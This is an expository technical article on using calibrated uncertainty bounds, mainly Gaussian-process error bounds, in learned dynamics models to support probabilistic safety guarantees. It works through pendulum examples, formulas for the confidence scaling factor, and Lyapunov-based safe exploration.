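# Calibrated epistemic uncertainty in learned dynamics models as a basis for safety guarantees

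## Learned dynamics models and what a safety guarantee needs from them

A dynamics model is a function that predicts a system's next state from its current state and an action. Engineers have traditionally derived such functions from the laws of physics, but a learned dynamics model is one that an algorithm has fitted to recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed. A controller can then plan by running many candidate actions through the model and choosing the ones with the best predicted results. Researchers usually call the model a world model when its inputs are rich observations, such as camera images, and it makes predictions in a compressed internal ("latent") state. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *World Models* that some researchers use the term to mean only a learned transition function with a reward predictor, while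 others mean a general-purpose simulator.

No learned model is accurate everywhere, because its training data cover some situations well and others hardly at all. A controller that trusts a bad prediction can crash a car. Researchers in control and machine learning have therefore developed methods that estimate the error of each prediction and allow an action only if the system would stay safe under every model consistent with the data. Under suitable conditions, this gives a proof of safety with a stated probability, such as 95%. The theory is most developed for Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions that give a mean prediction and a variance at each input. Neural networks handle images far better, and researchers often use the disagreement among an ensemble of separately trained networks to measure epistemic uncertainty, but the theorems for Gaussian processes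 do not automatically apply to neural networks.

### A pendulum with unknown friction

A motor that balances a pendulum upright makes a good small example. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, simulate one whose motion follows

ml²ψ″ = gml sin ψ − λψ′ + u,

where ψ is the angle from upright, ψ′ and ψ″ are its speed and acceleration, m is the mass, l the length, g gravity, λ the friction coefficient and u the torque from the motor. The motor is weak, so beyond a certain angle the pendulum falls whatever the controller does. The physical model that Berkenkamp and colleagues give their algorithm at the start has too small a mass and no friction at all, and the algorithm must correct it from data without ever letting the pendulum fall.

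Suppose the pendulum has a mass of 1 kg, a length of 1 m and a maximum motor torque of 4.9 newton-metres. Gravity pulls with a torque of 9.8 sin ψ, so the motor can hold the pendulum up to 30 degrees from upright. If the pendulum passes through upright while the motor pushes back as hard as it can, then without friction it turns around before 30 degrees only if its speed at upright is below 1.58 radians per second. With λ = 0.5 the limit is about 1.72, and with λ = 1 it is about 1.86, because friction slows the outward swing. A controller whose model overestimates friction will therefore allow speeds from which the motor cannot recover, and the pendulum will fall.

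The uncertainty about λ is epistemic, meaning that it comes from limited data or knowledge and that more data can reduce it. If gusts of wind also push the pendulum about at random, the same state and torque will lead to slightly different next states each time. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from randomness in the system or its measurement. Repeating the experiment many times will give a good estimate of how strong the gusts are but will not predict the next one. A safety argument has to allow for both kinds of uncertainty. A controller can reduce the epistemic part by collecting data, but its predictions can be badly wrong where it has no data.

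The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the chosen model. Adding a wind sensor to the pendulum makes part of the gust predictable, so the uncertainty about that part changes from aleatoric to epistemic. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), a widely used introduction, treats the distinction this way.

More data may not reduce uncertainty about a region if none of it comes from there. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two regions and a hidden bit. Every label is a fair coin flip in the region that supplies all the training data, while the label in the other region equals the hidden bit. No amount of data from the training region reveals the bit, but a single observation from the other region does. The pendulum has the same problem if the learner sees only slow swings and air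 resistance behaves differently at speed. Safe learning has this problem by design, because a careful controller gathers data only where it already knows it is safe. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, prove that such a controller can enlarge its safe zone only if data inside the zone can correct the model outside it, and that this requires some assumption of continuity. Some assumption about how the system behaves in unvisited places is therefore unavoidable, and much of the disagreement in this field is about which assumption is believable.

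### The three-step argument

Nearly all the guarantees share one form. In it, f* is the true dynamics, F is a set of plausible models built from the data, and δ is a small probability of failure, such as 0.05.

1. Containment: with probability at least 1 − δ, the set F contains f*.
2. Robustness: the chosen policy (the rule that picks actions) is safe under every model in F.
3. Conclusion: with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy is safe on the true system.

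The conclusion follows directly, because whenever F contains f*, the true system is one of the models that the robustness step covers.

Suppose the data put the pendulum's friction λ between 0.1 and 1 with 95% probability, with a best estimate of 0.5. The worst case is the lowest friction, 0.1, where the speed limit is about 1.61 radians per second, so a controller that caps the speed at 1.6 is safe for every λ in that range. If the true value is 0.2, the limit is about 1.64. The 1.6 cap is still safe, but a controller that used only the best estimate and allowed 1.7 would drop the pendulum.

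Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, give perhaps the clearest version of such a guarantee. Their set contains every function that stays within β standard deviations σ of the model's mean prediction μ at every state and action, where β is a scaling factor (they write it as √β). They cite a theorem that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this set contains the true dynamics at all times during learning. They then permit only policies that, for every function in the set, keep the system within its constraints and return it to a known safe region. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use the same kind of set but define safety less strictly, as keeping the expected total cost under a budget. Their method switches to a conservative backup policy whenever that budget would be at risk under the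 worst plausible model. For Berkenkamp and colleagues, safety means never leaving the region from which the pendulum can recover. So "safe with probability 1 − δ" can mean different things in different papers.

Containment and robustness conflict. A large enough set is sure to contain the true dynamics, but there may be no policy that is safe for every model in it, and then the controller can do nothing. A smaller set allows bolder behaviour but may exclude the true dynamics. The theorem allows this with probability δ, and when it happens the argument gives no protection. If the assumptions behind δ fail, the actual probability of exclusion could be anything.

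### Why the bound must hold everywhere at once

Containment depends on a uniform error bound. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error ‖f*(x, u) − μ(x, u)‖ is at most βσ(x, u) for all states x, all actions u and any number of measurements. Safe-learning researchers call a model with this property "well-calibrated".

Elsewhere in machine learning, "calibrated" usually means something much weaker. Under average calibration, 90% intervals contain the truth 90% of the time over some distribution of inputs. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) uses the word in roughly this sense, requiring predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies. With calibration, their agent matched the best results of the time on a simulated running robot using half the samples. This is evidence of better performance,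 but average calibration doesn't give containment, because the intervals may still always be wrong in some region of the inputs.

A planner tends to find the inputs where a learned model is too optimistic. Suppose a model is right on 99% of inputs, and on the other 1% it predicts an excellent outcome when the true outcome is a fall. If a planner draws 100 random candidate actions and executes the one the model scores highest, it will choose a bad action whenever the candidates include one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With 500 candidates the probability is 99.3%, so a more thorough search makes a fall more likely. Real errors are less neatly arranged and some are pessimistic, but the planner still selects the optimistic ones.

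Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, prove this for a single decision under a learned constraint, with no dynamics. They add a safety margin to the learned constraint using conformal prediction, which sets the margin from errors on held-out data. They then construct a problem in which the margin covers random inputs at exactly the intended rate, but the share of chosen decisions that violate the true constraint can be any number from 0 to 1. Raising the coverage rate does not help there, because the optimiser always chooses one of two corners of the allowed region, and the error is largest at one of them.

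Their experiments on two simulated chemical plants and a water network show how severe this problem is in less contrived cases. The margin covered between 89% and 94% of random inputs, yet between 35% and 49% of the optimiser's decisions violated the true constraint with the margin, compared with between 37% and 51% without it. In a follow-up on the two plants, coverage at the chosen decisions fell as low as 17%. In almost every run, the margin covered random points just as close to the constraint boundary better than it covered the chosen decisions. This suggests that the low coverage comes from the optimiser's selection of points rather than from a model that is poor near the boundary.

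The effect also occurs outside engineering. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated matching refugees to cities in a setting where no policy could beat random assignment. The standard method, which optimises against a predictive model and then uses a model to evaluate the result, estimated employment gains of around 60%. They also prove that such false gains can appear even when the model is accurate, stable and well-calibrated on historical data.

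Learned world models show the same pattern. In an early case, Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) trained an agent to play Doom entirely inside a neural network's simulation of the game. The agent learned to extinguish incoming fireballs, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes is impossible in the real game. Making the simulation more random reduced the problem. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) gives a recent example from robotics. Its model predicted that a gripper that missed a cube would "magically" pick it up, and planning through the model produced plans that relied on this error. Retraining the model on the failed attempts recovered much of the lost performance, but it is still unclear when the problem will return.

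Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, measured this gap using a fixed world model for a maze task. They reset the simulator to the same state each time and compared the model's predictions of how close each plan would end to the goal with how close it actually ended. The model was too optimistic by an average of 1.9, in units of squared distance in its latent space, for action sequences taken from recorded data, and by 17.4 for sequences found by a long search against the model. Real progress stalled after the first 10 to 30 search steps, while predicted progress continued. This matters for safety because a test on recorded data would have shown only the smaller error.

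In principle, a safety guarantee needs a bound only at the states and actions that the policy will visit. But the planner chooses those after seeing the model, so the straightforward remedy is a uniform bound, which covers every possible choice in advance. Thind and colleagues offer a weaker remedy, which checks a sample of the optimiser's own decisions against the truth. It works when such checks are feasible and future problems resemble the sampled ones, but neither condition can be relied on for a robot that is still learning.

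A uniform bound is hard to verify and can be too conservative in practice. *Beyond Pinball Loss* (2020) notes that finite data cannot generally verify calibration at each individual input without added assumptions. In their pendulum experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues set β = 2 because the theoretical value was too conservative for efficient learning. They acknowledge that this gives high probability at each state separately rather than over all states jointly. Wide intervals do not solve the problem, because a controller can do little with them if no action is safe for everything they contain. *Uncertainty Toolbox* (2021) warns that a model can be calibrated on average and still uninformative.

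### Why AI safety researchers care

In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a research programme called Guaranteed Safe AI, which applies the robustness step above to advanced AI systems in general. The proposal has three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, a safety specification that describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. If the world model is wrong about something that matters, the system can be dangerous even though the proof is valid. One way to address this is to use a set of models that contains the truth with known probability, which is why results about pendulums and racing cars interest people concerned about advanced AI. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists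 world models with formal guarantees among its priorities but acknowledges that they "remain challenging to construct". Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, adds that current world models are mostly built to predict, and that the uncertainty bounds and operating assumptions a safety case depends on are often not part of the model.

### Kinds of evidence

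Several kinds of evidence bear on whether learned models can support a safety guarantee, and they support different parts of the argument. Theorems establish that safety follows from stated assumptions, but not that a given system meets them. Simulations in which the researcher knows the true function can test whether it stays within the model's uncertainty bounds at every input, and can show what happens when an assumption is deliberately broken. Measurements on real environments can refute an assumption such as smoothness, but can support it only at the points sampled. Benchmark experiments compare neural-network methods and show whether their uncertainty tends to rise where their errors do, which is much weaker than a bound on the error. Tests on held-out data establish average calibration for inputs like those in the test. Only trials of complete systems, in simulators or on robots, test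 all the parts working together, but they are weak evidence about rare failures. A hundred independent runs without an accident are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with an accident rate of nearly 3%.

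## Theory: confidence bounds for Gaussian process models

Gaussian process (GP) regression starts with a prior probability distribution over functions and updates it by Bayes' rule as measurements come in. The kernel k(x, x′) defines the prior by setting the covariance between the function's values at any two inputs x and x′. One common kernel is the squared exponential, k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/ℓ²), where ℓ is the length-scale. Function values are nearly equal at inputs much closer together than ℓ and almost unrelated at inputs several length-scales apart. For the pendulum, x could be the speed and f(x) the friction torque. With a length-scale of 1, a measurement at 1 radian per second is then very informative about the friction at 1.1 and almost uninformative about the friction at 5. In a full dynamics model, x contains the state and the action, and researchers usually fit one GP to each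 component of the next state.

Suppose there are N measurements yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ, where εᵢ is noise. Let K be the N × N matrix of kernel values between the measured inputs, k(x) the vector of kernel values between those inputs and a new input x, y the vector of measurements, and λ the noise variance that the user assumes. The updated distribution is again a GP, with mean and variance

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y

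σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k(x).

The posterior mean at x is a weighted sum of the measurements, with weights h(x) = (K + λI)⁻¹k(x). The variance is k(x, x) before any measurements and falls near the data. With k(x, x) = 1, λ = 0.01 and a single measurement, the standard deviation σ is about 0.1 at the measured input and 1 far from it.

For a fixed kernel, σ² depends on where the measurements were taken but not on the measured values y, so the intervals do not widen even when the data vary far more than the kernel implies.

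### The function space of a kernel

Every kernel generates a space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The basic members are weighted sums of kernel functions, f = Σ αᵢ k(·, xᵢ), and the space also contains the limits of such sums. The squared RKHS norm of a sum is

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

A bound on this norm limits the size and steepness of a function. A function with norm at most B satisfies |f(x)| ≤ B√k(x, x), so when k(x, x) = 1, a function with norm at most 10 stays between −10 and 10. With the squared exponential kernel and ℓ = 1, a function that takes the value 1 at one input and −1 at an input one unit away must have a norm of at least 1.8. If the two inputs are 0.1 apart, the norm must be at least 14.2.

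The assumption that the true function lies in the space of a common kernel is mild. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2024) note in *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise* that the spaces of most kernels used in practice contain functions arbitrarily close to any continuous function. Finding an upper bound B on the function's norm in that space is much harder. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that engineers cannot currently derive such a bound from what they usually know about a machine.

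### Why a posterior interval is not a guarantee

The GP posterior gives a 95% interval at each input x, μ(x) ± 1.96σ(x). Given the prior and the data, the function's value at x lies in this interval with probability 95%. A particular pendulum, though, has one fixed friction curve, and the interval need not contain that curve's value at x in 95% of repeated experiments.

Suppose the true function is f = 10k(·, x₂), a bump of height 10 centred at x₂, and the only measurement is far from x₂. The posterior interval at x₂ is about ±2 around zero. If a researcher repeats the experiment a thousand times with fresh noise, the interval misses the true value of 10 every time.

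The uniform bound |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) is frequentist: it treats the function as fixed and only the noise as random. It holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every function f with norm at most B. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, point out that robust control needs this kind of bound because the controller must work on one particular system. The bound still uses the GP formulas for μ and σ but not their Bayesian interpretation, so the guarantee depends on proving that the scaling factor β is large enough.

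### Formulas for β

Srinivas and colleagues published the first such bound in 2010, for the problem of finding the maximum of an unknown function by querying it repeatedly. For noise with a hard limit, their theorem allows

β² = 2B² + 300 γ ln³(N/δ),

up to a shift by one in how the rounds are counted. Here γ is the maximum information gain, the most that N noisy measurements can reveal about the function:

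γ = max ½ ln det(I + K/λ),

where the maximum runs over all choices of N inputs. Measurements of unrelated values each add information, while repeats at one input add less and less. With λ = 0.01, the quantity ½ ln det(I + K/λ) is 4.6 for 100 measurements at a single input and 231 for 100 measurements at widely separated ones.

Chowdhury and Gopalan removed the large constants in 2017. Their version is

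β = B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))),

where R describes the noise. The noise must be R-sub-Gaussian, which means that, given everything that has happened so far, it has mean zero and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. Normal noise qualifies, and so does zero-mean noise that never exceeds R in size. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, report that most analyses of safe Bayesian optimisation, a way of tuning a machine while trying only safe settings, rely on this version.

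The information gain is awkward to compute, because it is a maximum over every data set that the learner might have collected. In 2021 Fiedler and colleagues observed that a controller needs its bound only after the data are in, so the determinant of the actual data can replace the worst case. The best formula of this type is

β = B + (R/√λ) √(2 ln(√det(I + K/λ) / δ)).

Fiedler and colleagues trace this confidence bound to a doctoral thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori that machine learning researchers have seldom used. *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023) later derived an inequality nearly equivalent to the one behind the bound.

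Anyone who copies these formulas should check the constants. The theorem in the 2021 paper omits the factor 1/√λ, although its proof includes it. The 2024 paper restores that factor but omits the square root on the determinant. This makes β slightly larger than necessary, but the guarantee still holds.

### Why the bound holds at every input

The prediction error splits into a part due to missing data and a part due to noise:

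f(x) − μ(x) = [f(x) − Σ hᵢ(x) f(xᵢ)] − Σ hᵢ(x) εᵢ.

The bracket is the error that would remain if the measurements were free of noise. In an RKHS, f(x) equals the inner product of f with k(·, x), so the bracket is the inner product of f with k(·, x) − Σ hᵢ(x) k(·, xᵢ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its absolute value is at most the product of the two norms. The norm of f is at most B, and the other norm equals √(σ²(x) − λ‖h(x)‖²), which is at most σ(x). The bracket is therefore at most Bσ(x) in absolute value, and this bound requires no probabilistic argument.

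The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality also limits the noise part, to (σ(x)/√λ)·√Q, where

Q = εᵀK(K + λI)⁻¹ε.

Q does not depend on x, so if Q is small, the bound holds at every input simultaneously, even when there are infinitely many. An unlucky draw of the noise can make Q large.

It remains to show that Q is rarely large. The argument is easiest to follow as a gambling game. Pick any function g and give a gambler a starting wealth of 1, which after N measurements becomes

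exp(Σ [g(xᵢ)εᵢ/R − g(xᵢ)²/2]).

Under the sub-Gaussian condition, the expected wealth does not increase in any round. Averaging over functions g drawn from a GP with kernel k/λ preserves this property, and the averaged wealth is exactly exp(Q/2R²)/√det(I + K/λ). A gambler who starts with 1, never goes into debt and never has favourable odds reaches a wealth of 1/δ with probability at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, Q stays below 2R² ln(√det(I + K/λ)/δ) for all N simultaneously. Substituting this bound into the noise part gives the formula for β.

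The proof uses the random functions g only for calculation and does not assume that f is random. Each input in the game can also depend on earlier measurements, so the bound still holds for data collected by a learning controller.

Each symbol in the formula carries an assumption or a choice:

- The kernel k must generate a space that contains the true function.
- B must be at least as large as the norm of that function.
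- R must cover the real noise, which must also have mean zero given the past. A sensor with a constant offset violates this unless the user knows the offset and subtracts it.
- λ is a free choice. It need not equal the real noise variance, but it affects both μ and σ.
- δ is the probability, over the noise, that the bound fails somewhere.

### A worked example

Take B = 10, R = 0.1, λ = 0.01, δ = 0.01 and k(x, x) = 1, with a single measurement. Then R/√λ = 1 and det(I + K/λ) = 101, so β = 10 + √(ln 101 + 2 ln 100) ≈ 13.7. (Without the square root on the determinant it is 14.3.) The interval is about ±1.4 at the measured input and ±13.7 far away. The far interval is useless, because the norm bound alone gives ±10. The heuristic β = 2, which Berkenkamp and colleagues used for their pendulum, would give ±0.2 and ±2, but the bump of height 10 rises far outside ±2.

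The older formulas do much worse on the same problem. The formula of Srinivas and colleagues gives a β in the hundreds. Chowdhury and Gopalan's gives only 10.3, but their theorem requires the GP's assumed noise variance to be 1 + 2/N, which is 3 here, as Reed and colleagues point out. With so much assumed noise, a single measurement hardly reduces σ, and the interval at the measured input is about ±9. Comparing values of β is therefore informative only if the σ that each one multiplies is computed with the same λ.

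More data do not reduce β, because the determinant only grows. β is 14.3 after 100 measurements at the same input and 31.7 after 100 at widely separated inputs. The interval at a measured input can still shrink, because σ falls faster than β grows. After the 100 measurements at the same input, σ there is 0.01 and the interval is ±0.14.

### Wrong kernels and unknown hyperparameters

In practice, the user picks a family of kernels and estimates its hyperparameters, such as the length-scale, from the same data. The theorem doesn't cover this, because it takes the kernel as given. Fiedler and colleagues prove that the bound still holds unchanged if the chosen kernel's function space contains the true kernel's, and no function in the true kernel's space has a larger norm in the chosen kernel's space. They conclude that a squared exponential kernel with a length-scale that is too short is harmless.

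Shortening the length-scale can increase a function's norm. For example, exp(−x²) has norm 1 under the kernel with ℓ = 1 and norm 1.23 under the kernel with ℓ = 0.5. In general the norm can grow by a factor of up to (true length-scale/chosen length-scale)^(d/2), where d is the number of input dimensions, so B has to grow by that factor too. Halving the length-scale gives a factor of 1.4 for one input and 32 for ten. A length-scale that is too long is worse, because the space then leaves out some of the rougher functions, and in simulations the bound fails more often than δ allows.

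Fiedler and colleagues also prove a bound for a kernel that differs from the true one by at most ε̃ at every pair of inputs. The bound replaces λ with λ + Nε̃ inside β, adds a term to σ², and adds an offset proportional to the size of the measurements. The offset remains even where σ is zero. In their test, the band covered the true function every time, but its average width was about 95. The functions had norm 2, so the norm bound alone gives a band of width 4, and the theorem is of no practical use, at least for a kernel error of that size.

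*Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (Capone et al., 2021) treats the hyperparameters as uncertain. The method computes a confidence region for them and derives an error bound from it, without requiring limits on their values in advance. On regression benchmarks, this bound performed better than those from a standard GP and a fully Bayesian GP, which averages over hyperparameters. The user still has to choose the kernel family.

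### A bound for functions drawn from the prior

Some researchers avoid B by taking the Bayesian prior literally. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2023), in *Episodic Gaussian Process-Based Learning Control with Vanishing Tracking Errors*, building on a bound that they published in 2019, assume that f is a random draw from the GP prior. At any single input the error then follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ(x). They lay a fine grid of M points over the region of interest, require the normal bound to hold at every grid point, and use continuity to cover the gaps. The result is

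|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ √(2 ln(M/δ)) σ(x) + a small allowance for the gaps.

On an interval of length 10 with 5,000 grid points and δ = 0.01, the factor is 5.1. In the worked example, the resulting bound is about ±0.5 at the measured input and ±5.1 far from it, which is much tighter than the RKHS bound.

The two assumptions cover different functions. For the squared exponential kernel, a function drawn from the prior has an infinite RKHS norm with probability 1, so no finite B bounds its norm. Conversely, the bump of height 10 has a finite norm but is ten standard deviations out under the prior, and the Bayesian bound misses it every time. Lederer and colleagues acknowledge that the true function should have high probability density under the prior, and consider this achievable in practice by tuning the kernel or recalibrating the model after training.

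Whether that is good enough depends on what δ is supposed to mean. If a factory builds thousands of machines whose friction curves vary as the prior describes, a 99% guarantee is a claim about the fleet, but for a single machine it is a statement of belief about that machine. Fiedler and colleagues reject the Bayesian version for robust control because a robust controller is supposed to work in the worst case.

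### The tightest bounds of 2025 and 2026

The proof above is wasteful in two places. It replaces √(σ² − λ‖h‖²) by the larger σ, and it applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the noise, which charges for noise even at inputs far from any measurement, where noise has no effect on the prediction. Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, avoid both. Their bound for sub-Gaussian noise has the form

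B√(σ²(x) − λ‖h(x)‖²) + cR‖h(x)‖ + Δ,

where c comes from a union bound over a grid and Δ is the allowance for the gaps. The price is that c depends on the size and dimension of the region, though only through a logarithm under the square root. Reed and colleagues had already separated the two parts for noise with a hard limit, but their probability statement holds at each input separately, and so does the corollary that they call uniform.

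In simulations with up to 1,000 measurements and one to three input dimensions, Teutsch and colleagues obtained smaller uncertainty regions in every setting than Abbasi-Yadkori's formula gave, and the advantage grew with the dimension. An alternative from Fiedler and colleagues' 2021 paper was up to 7.5% better with few measurements but became worse as data accumulated, because its scaling grows with √N. Teutsch and colleagues also prove bounds for correlated and heavier-tailed noise. If only the variance of the noise is known, however, c grows with the square root of the number of grid points, and they acknowledge that this limits the bound's use.

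Other recent work drops probability altogether. Lahr, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise*, assume that the sum of the squared noise values is at most Γ². They then compute the largest and smallest values that any function with norm at most B could take at x while still agreeing with the data. The answer has the familiar form μ + βσ, with

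β² = B² + Γ²/λ − yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y,

minimised over λ separately at each input. The last term is the part of the norm budget that fitting the data has already used up, so here, unlike in the formula for σ, the measured values do affect the width. No bound built on the same information can be tighter, and the noise may be biased or correlated.

The table shows these bounds for the worked example, on an interval of length 10 with ℓ = 1. We assume the noise is independent, has mean zero and never exceeds 0.1, so that all the noise assumptions hold.

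| Bound | Half-width at the measured input | Half-width far away | What it assumes about f |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 0.2 | 2 | no proof |
| Norm bound alone | 10 | 10 | norm at most 10 |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan | 9 | 10.3 | norm at most 10 |
| Abbasi-Yadkori | 1.4 | 13.7 | norm at most 10 |
| Teutsch and colleagues | 0.8 | 10.0 | norm at most 10 |
| Lahr and colleagues | 0.1 | 10 | norm at most 10 |
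| Lederer and colleagues | 0.5 | 5.1 | drawn from the prior |

Which bound is tighter at the measured input depends on the number of measurements. Lahr and colleagues compared their bound with Abbasi-Yadkori's on random functions with up to 1,000 measurements. Their bound was much tighter at first but then stopped improving, because it allows for the worst case, where all the noise pushes the measurements in the same direction and averaging does not help. Abbasi-Yadkori's probabilistic bound kept shrinking, but Lahr and colleagues warn that its intervals may mislead if the noise is not independent with mean zero.

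A follow-up by the same group, *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026), extends the method to functions with several outputs, as a dynamics model usually has, and to noise whose limits depend on direction. Their example is a simulated quadrotor in wind that blows harder horizontally than vertically. Any choice of the noise parameters gives a valid bound, so a planner can tighten the bound while it searches for an action and stop at any time without losing the guarantee. Solving for the exact optimum took a standard convex solver 0.66 seconds on average with 100 data points and about 300 seconds with 1,000, far too slow for a controller that must act many times a second.

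None of these improvements changes the last column of the table. In the example, the half-width far from the data is 10 because B is 10, and even an optimal bound would give the same value there. Teutsch et al. and Lahr et al. both list a wrong kernel and a wrong B among the limitations that their bounds share with earlier ones. The 2025 paper adds that practitioners usually tune the kernel with cross-validation and estimate B from the data.

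## Theory: from a confidence bound to a safe controller

The bound |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) limits the error of one prediction, but a controller acts thousands of times, and each step starts where the last one ended. The bound is uniform, meaning it holds at every state and action at once, so a controller can rely on it at every step without increasing the failure probability δ. If the bound instead had an independent 5% chance of failing at each step, it would hold throughout fewer than 1% of 100-step runs. Errors within the bound can still add up over a run, and methods differ mainly in how they deal with that.

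### Lyapunov functions

Berkenkamp and colleagues avoid long predictions by using a Lyapunov function, a standard tool of control theory. It assigns each state x a number v(x), which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. Suppose that a policy π lowers v in one step from every state in the region where v(x) ≤ c. The next state is then also in the region, so v falls again, and the system never leaves. If the dynamics are continuous, the system also converges to the goal, and the region is called a region of attraction.

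Energy is often a good candidate for v in a mechanical system. For their pendulum, Berkenkamp and colleagues instead use the total future penalty for being away from upright. A reinforcement learning algorithm, which improves a policy from experience, computes this total anyway.

A learner doesn't know f, so it cannot compute v at the next state, but it can compute an upper limit:

v(μ(x, u)) + L_v βσ(x, u).

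Here L_v is the Lipschitz constant of v, an upper limit on how fast v can change with its input. The true next state differs from the prediction μ by at most βσ, so the value of v there differs from v(μ) by at most L_v βσ. If v(μ) + L_v βσ is below v(x), v decreases on this step under every plausible model.

No computer can check infinitely many states this way, so Berkenkamp and colleagues check a grid in which every state lies within a distance τ of some grid point. At each grid point x, with u = π(x), they require

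v(μ(x, u)) + L_v βσ(x, u) < v(x) − [L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v] τ.

The extra margin on the right covers the states between grid points. Moving from a grid point to a nearby state changes v(x) by at most L_v τ. It also changes the policy's action by at most L_π τ, so the state and action together move by at most (L_π + 1)τ. The next state then moves by at most L_f (L_π + 1)τ, and its v changes by at most L_v L_f (L_π + 1)τ. By Theorem 2 of the paper, if every grid point with v(x) ≤ c passes this test, the region is a region of attraction of the true system with probability at least 1 − δ.

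A one-dimensional example shows how demanding the test is. The state x lies between −1 and 1, and the next state is 1.2x + u. Without control, x moves 20% further from zero at each step, while the policy u = −0.7x halves it. With v(x) = x², the constants are L_v = 2, L_f = 1.2 and L_π = 0.7, so the bracket equals 6.08. At x = 0.5, the policy lowers v from 0.25 to 0.0625. If the model's mean is exactly right and βσ = 0.05, the upper limit on the next v is 0.1625, and the test passes only if τ is below 0.0144.

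The test is harder to pass near the goal, where v is already small and cannot decrease much. With τ = 0.01 and βσ = 0.05, it passes only where |x| is above 0.46, and even with a perfect model it would pass only above 0.28. No grid is fine enough for it to pass at the goal itself. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore assume that v decreases inside an initial safe set, so the learner must already have a policy that works near the goal. In their experiment they also replace the global L_v with local values, which shrinks the margin where v is flat.

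The grid becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. If distance is the sum of the differences in each variable, keeping τ = 0.01 on a region two units wide in each direction takes 100 grid points for one state variable, 40,000 for two and about 26 billion for four. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest a grid that is finer only where necessary. They also point out that the check need not run in real time, because the controller can keep using the last certified policy indefinitely.

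### Growing the safe region

The learner starts from a policy π₀ that stabilises the system in some small region around the goal. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest designing it from a rough physical model, since most such models are accurate near the goal and get worse further away. The learner then repeats four steps:

1. Improve the policy, and find the largest c for which every grid point with v(x) ≤ c passes the test.
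2. List the state–action pairs in this region from which even the worst plausible next state still has v ≤ c.
3. Try the pair in the list with the widest confidence interval, using the current policy to get there.
4. Add the measurement to the Gaussian process.

The action in step 3 may push the system outwards, as long as the next state is inside the region, because the current policy can bring the system back from there. The learner therefore gets data about actions that its policy would never choose. Those data narrow the intervals, so more grid points pass the test and c can increase.

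Theorem 3 covers safety. With probability at least 1 − δ, the certified region lies inside the true region of attraction at every stage of learning. Theorem 4 concerns a Gaussian process whose norm bound B is correct, and adds two things. No trial action takes the system out of the true region, and after n* measurements the learner has explored at least as much as an idealised competitor that starts from the same safe set and can learn v at the next state to within ε. The number n* is the smallest one satisfying

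n*/(β²γ) ≥ 8q(m + 1) / (ln(1 + 1/R²) L_v² ε²),

where q is the number of state variables, m the number of grid pairs that the competitor can explore, R the measurement noise and γ the information gain. With q = 2, m = 1,000, R = 0.1, L_v = 1 and ε = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 350,000, and the learner needs that many measurements multiplied by β²γ. Theorem 4 therefore shows that safe exploration eventually succeeds, but it is no guide to how long it takes.

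The theorem also assumes that the learner can reach any state-action pair it needs to measure. Wendl and colleagues object that the method relies on manually resetting the system at every time step. The safety guarantee doesn't need this assumption, because any exploration strategy is safe as long as the certified policy takes over at the edge of the region.

In the pendulum experiment, the policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. The initial policy was optimal for the wrong physical model, so it pushed too weakly and was safe only in a small region. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown and still lay inside the true safe region. The pendulum had never fallen, and the new policy performed much better than the initial one.

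This is encouraging, but the theorems don't cover it, because with β fixed at 2 the intervals hold with high probability only at each state separately. The proof requires them to hold jointly, since a wrong interval at a single grid point can invalidate the region.

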